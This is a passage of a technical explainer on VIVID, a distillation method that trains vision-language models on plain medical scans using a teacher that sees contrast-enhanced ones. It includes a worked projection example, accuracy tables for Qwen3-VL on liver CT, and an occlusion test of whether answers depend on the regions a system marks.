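VIVID, the training method that Zhao and colleagues developed from their experiment with swapped attention weights and values, tries to improve what a model retrieves from the image. A teacher model receives the contrast-enhanced scan, and a student receives the plain scan of the same patient. Simply copying the teacher could train the student to state things that it cannot detect in a plain scan. VIVID therefore copies only part of the teacher's correction. For each token of the student's answer:

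1. The student and the teacher each compute probabilities for the next token. The difference between their log-probabilities is the teacher's correction, r.
2. The student runs again on the plain scan, but with half of the contrast scan's values mixed in at the patches that receive the most attention. The resulting change in its log-probabilities is u.
3. Training moves the student along u, by the amount that r and u have in common: d = u × (r · u) ÷ (u · u). If r and u point in opposite directions, d is 0.

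Suppose there are three answers, with r = (2, −1, −1) and u = (1, 0, −1). Then r · u = 3 and u · u = 2, so d = (1.5, 0, −1.5). The student learns to favour the first answer over the third, but the second does not change, because the contrast values did not affect it. A small additional term pulls the student directly towards the teacher. After training, the student needs only the plain scan.

The table gives the accuracy of two sizes of Qwen3-VL on liver CT, in per cent. "External" scans come from a different dataset.

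| Training | 2B, internal | 2B, external | 4B, internal | 4B, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 48.9 | 68.5 | 54.8 |
| VIVID with random patches | 65.7 | 49.8 | 71.1 | 56.5 |
| VIVID | 66.5 | 52.6 | 71.3 | 57.9 |

VIVID raised the larger model's average accuracy across liver, brain and breast scans from 78.0% to 79.5% on internal tests and from 70.8% to 72.1% on external ones. These gains are small compared with the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, which had already raised the internal average from 44.1% to 78.0%.

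VGRefine lacks a control like the version with random patches. On the internal scans, random patches gave the larger model almost all of the gain, so the choice of patches hardly mattered there. It mattered more on the external scans, especially for the smaller model. But the liver tests cover only 50 internal and 44 external patients, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

VIVID uses the model's own attention, rather than expert masks, to choose patches, and the student does not mark regions for the user. The main results compare accuracy and internal vectors. They include neither overlap with the lesions nor a test of whether hiding a lesion changes the student's answer more after training.

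### A test for any system that marks a region

A developer can check whether answers depend on the regions that a system marks without access to the model's internals:

1. Run the system and record its answer and the region it marks. Include wrong answers, since a doctor also needs to know what led to those.
2. Hide the marked region in the original image, before any cropping, and ask the same question again.
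3. Restore the region, hide an area of the same size and shape elsewhere, and ask once more.
4. Subtract the share of answers that changed in step 3 from the share that changed in step 2.

Lotfinia and colleagues used a score of this kind for regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. As one control, they hid the mirror-image region on the other side of the chest, which usually contains similar tissue. If the patient has fluid on both sides, this control also hides evidence, so it is better to try several positions.

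Suppose a developer tests 200 answers. Hiding the marked region changes 70 of them (35%), and hiding the other area changes 20 (10%); 12 answers change both times. The difference is 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 18 to 32). If both shares were 35%, the marked regions would matter no more than other parts of the image.

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) applied a similar test to a model's attention map on V\* Bench. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5% when the researchers hid the areas with the most attention, but only to 77.7% when they hid the same number of randomly chosen areas. So the attention map identified areas that the model needed. The check in Gurram's system for medical images also compares erasing a box with editing elsewhere in the image.

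The result is easier to interpret alongside the size of the regions. A system that always marks both lungs would probably do well on this test, because hiding them removes nearly everything of interest and no equal area of lung remains for the control. With forced crops, if the box stays fixed, the control hides only pixels that the answering model never receives, so it cannot change the answer. The developer should let the system choose a new crop each time part of the image is hidden, which also tests whether the choice of crop depends on the rest of the image.
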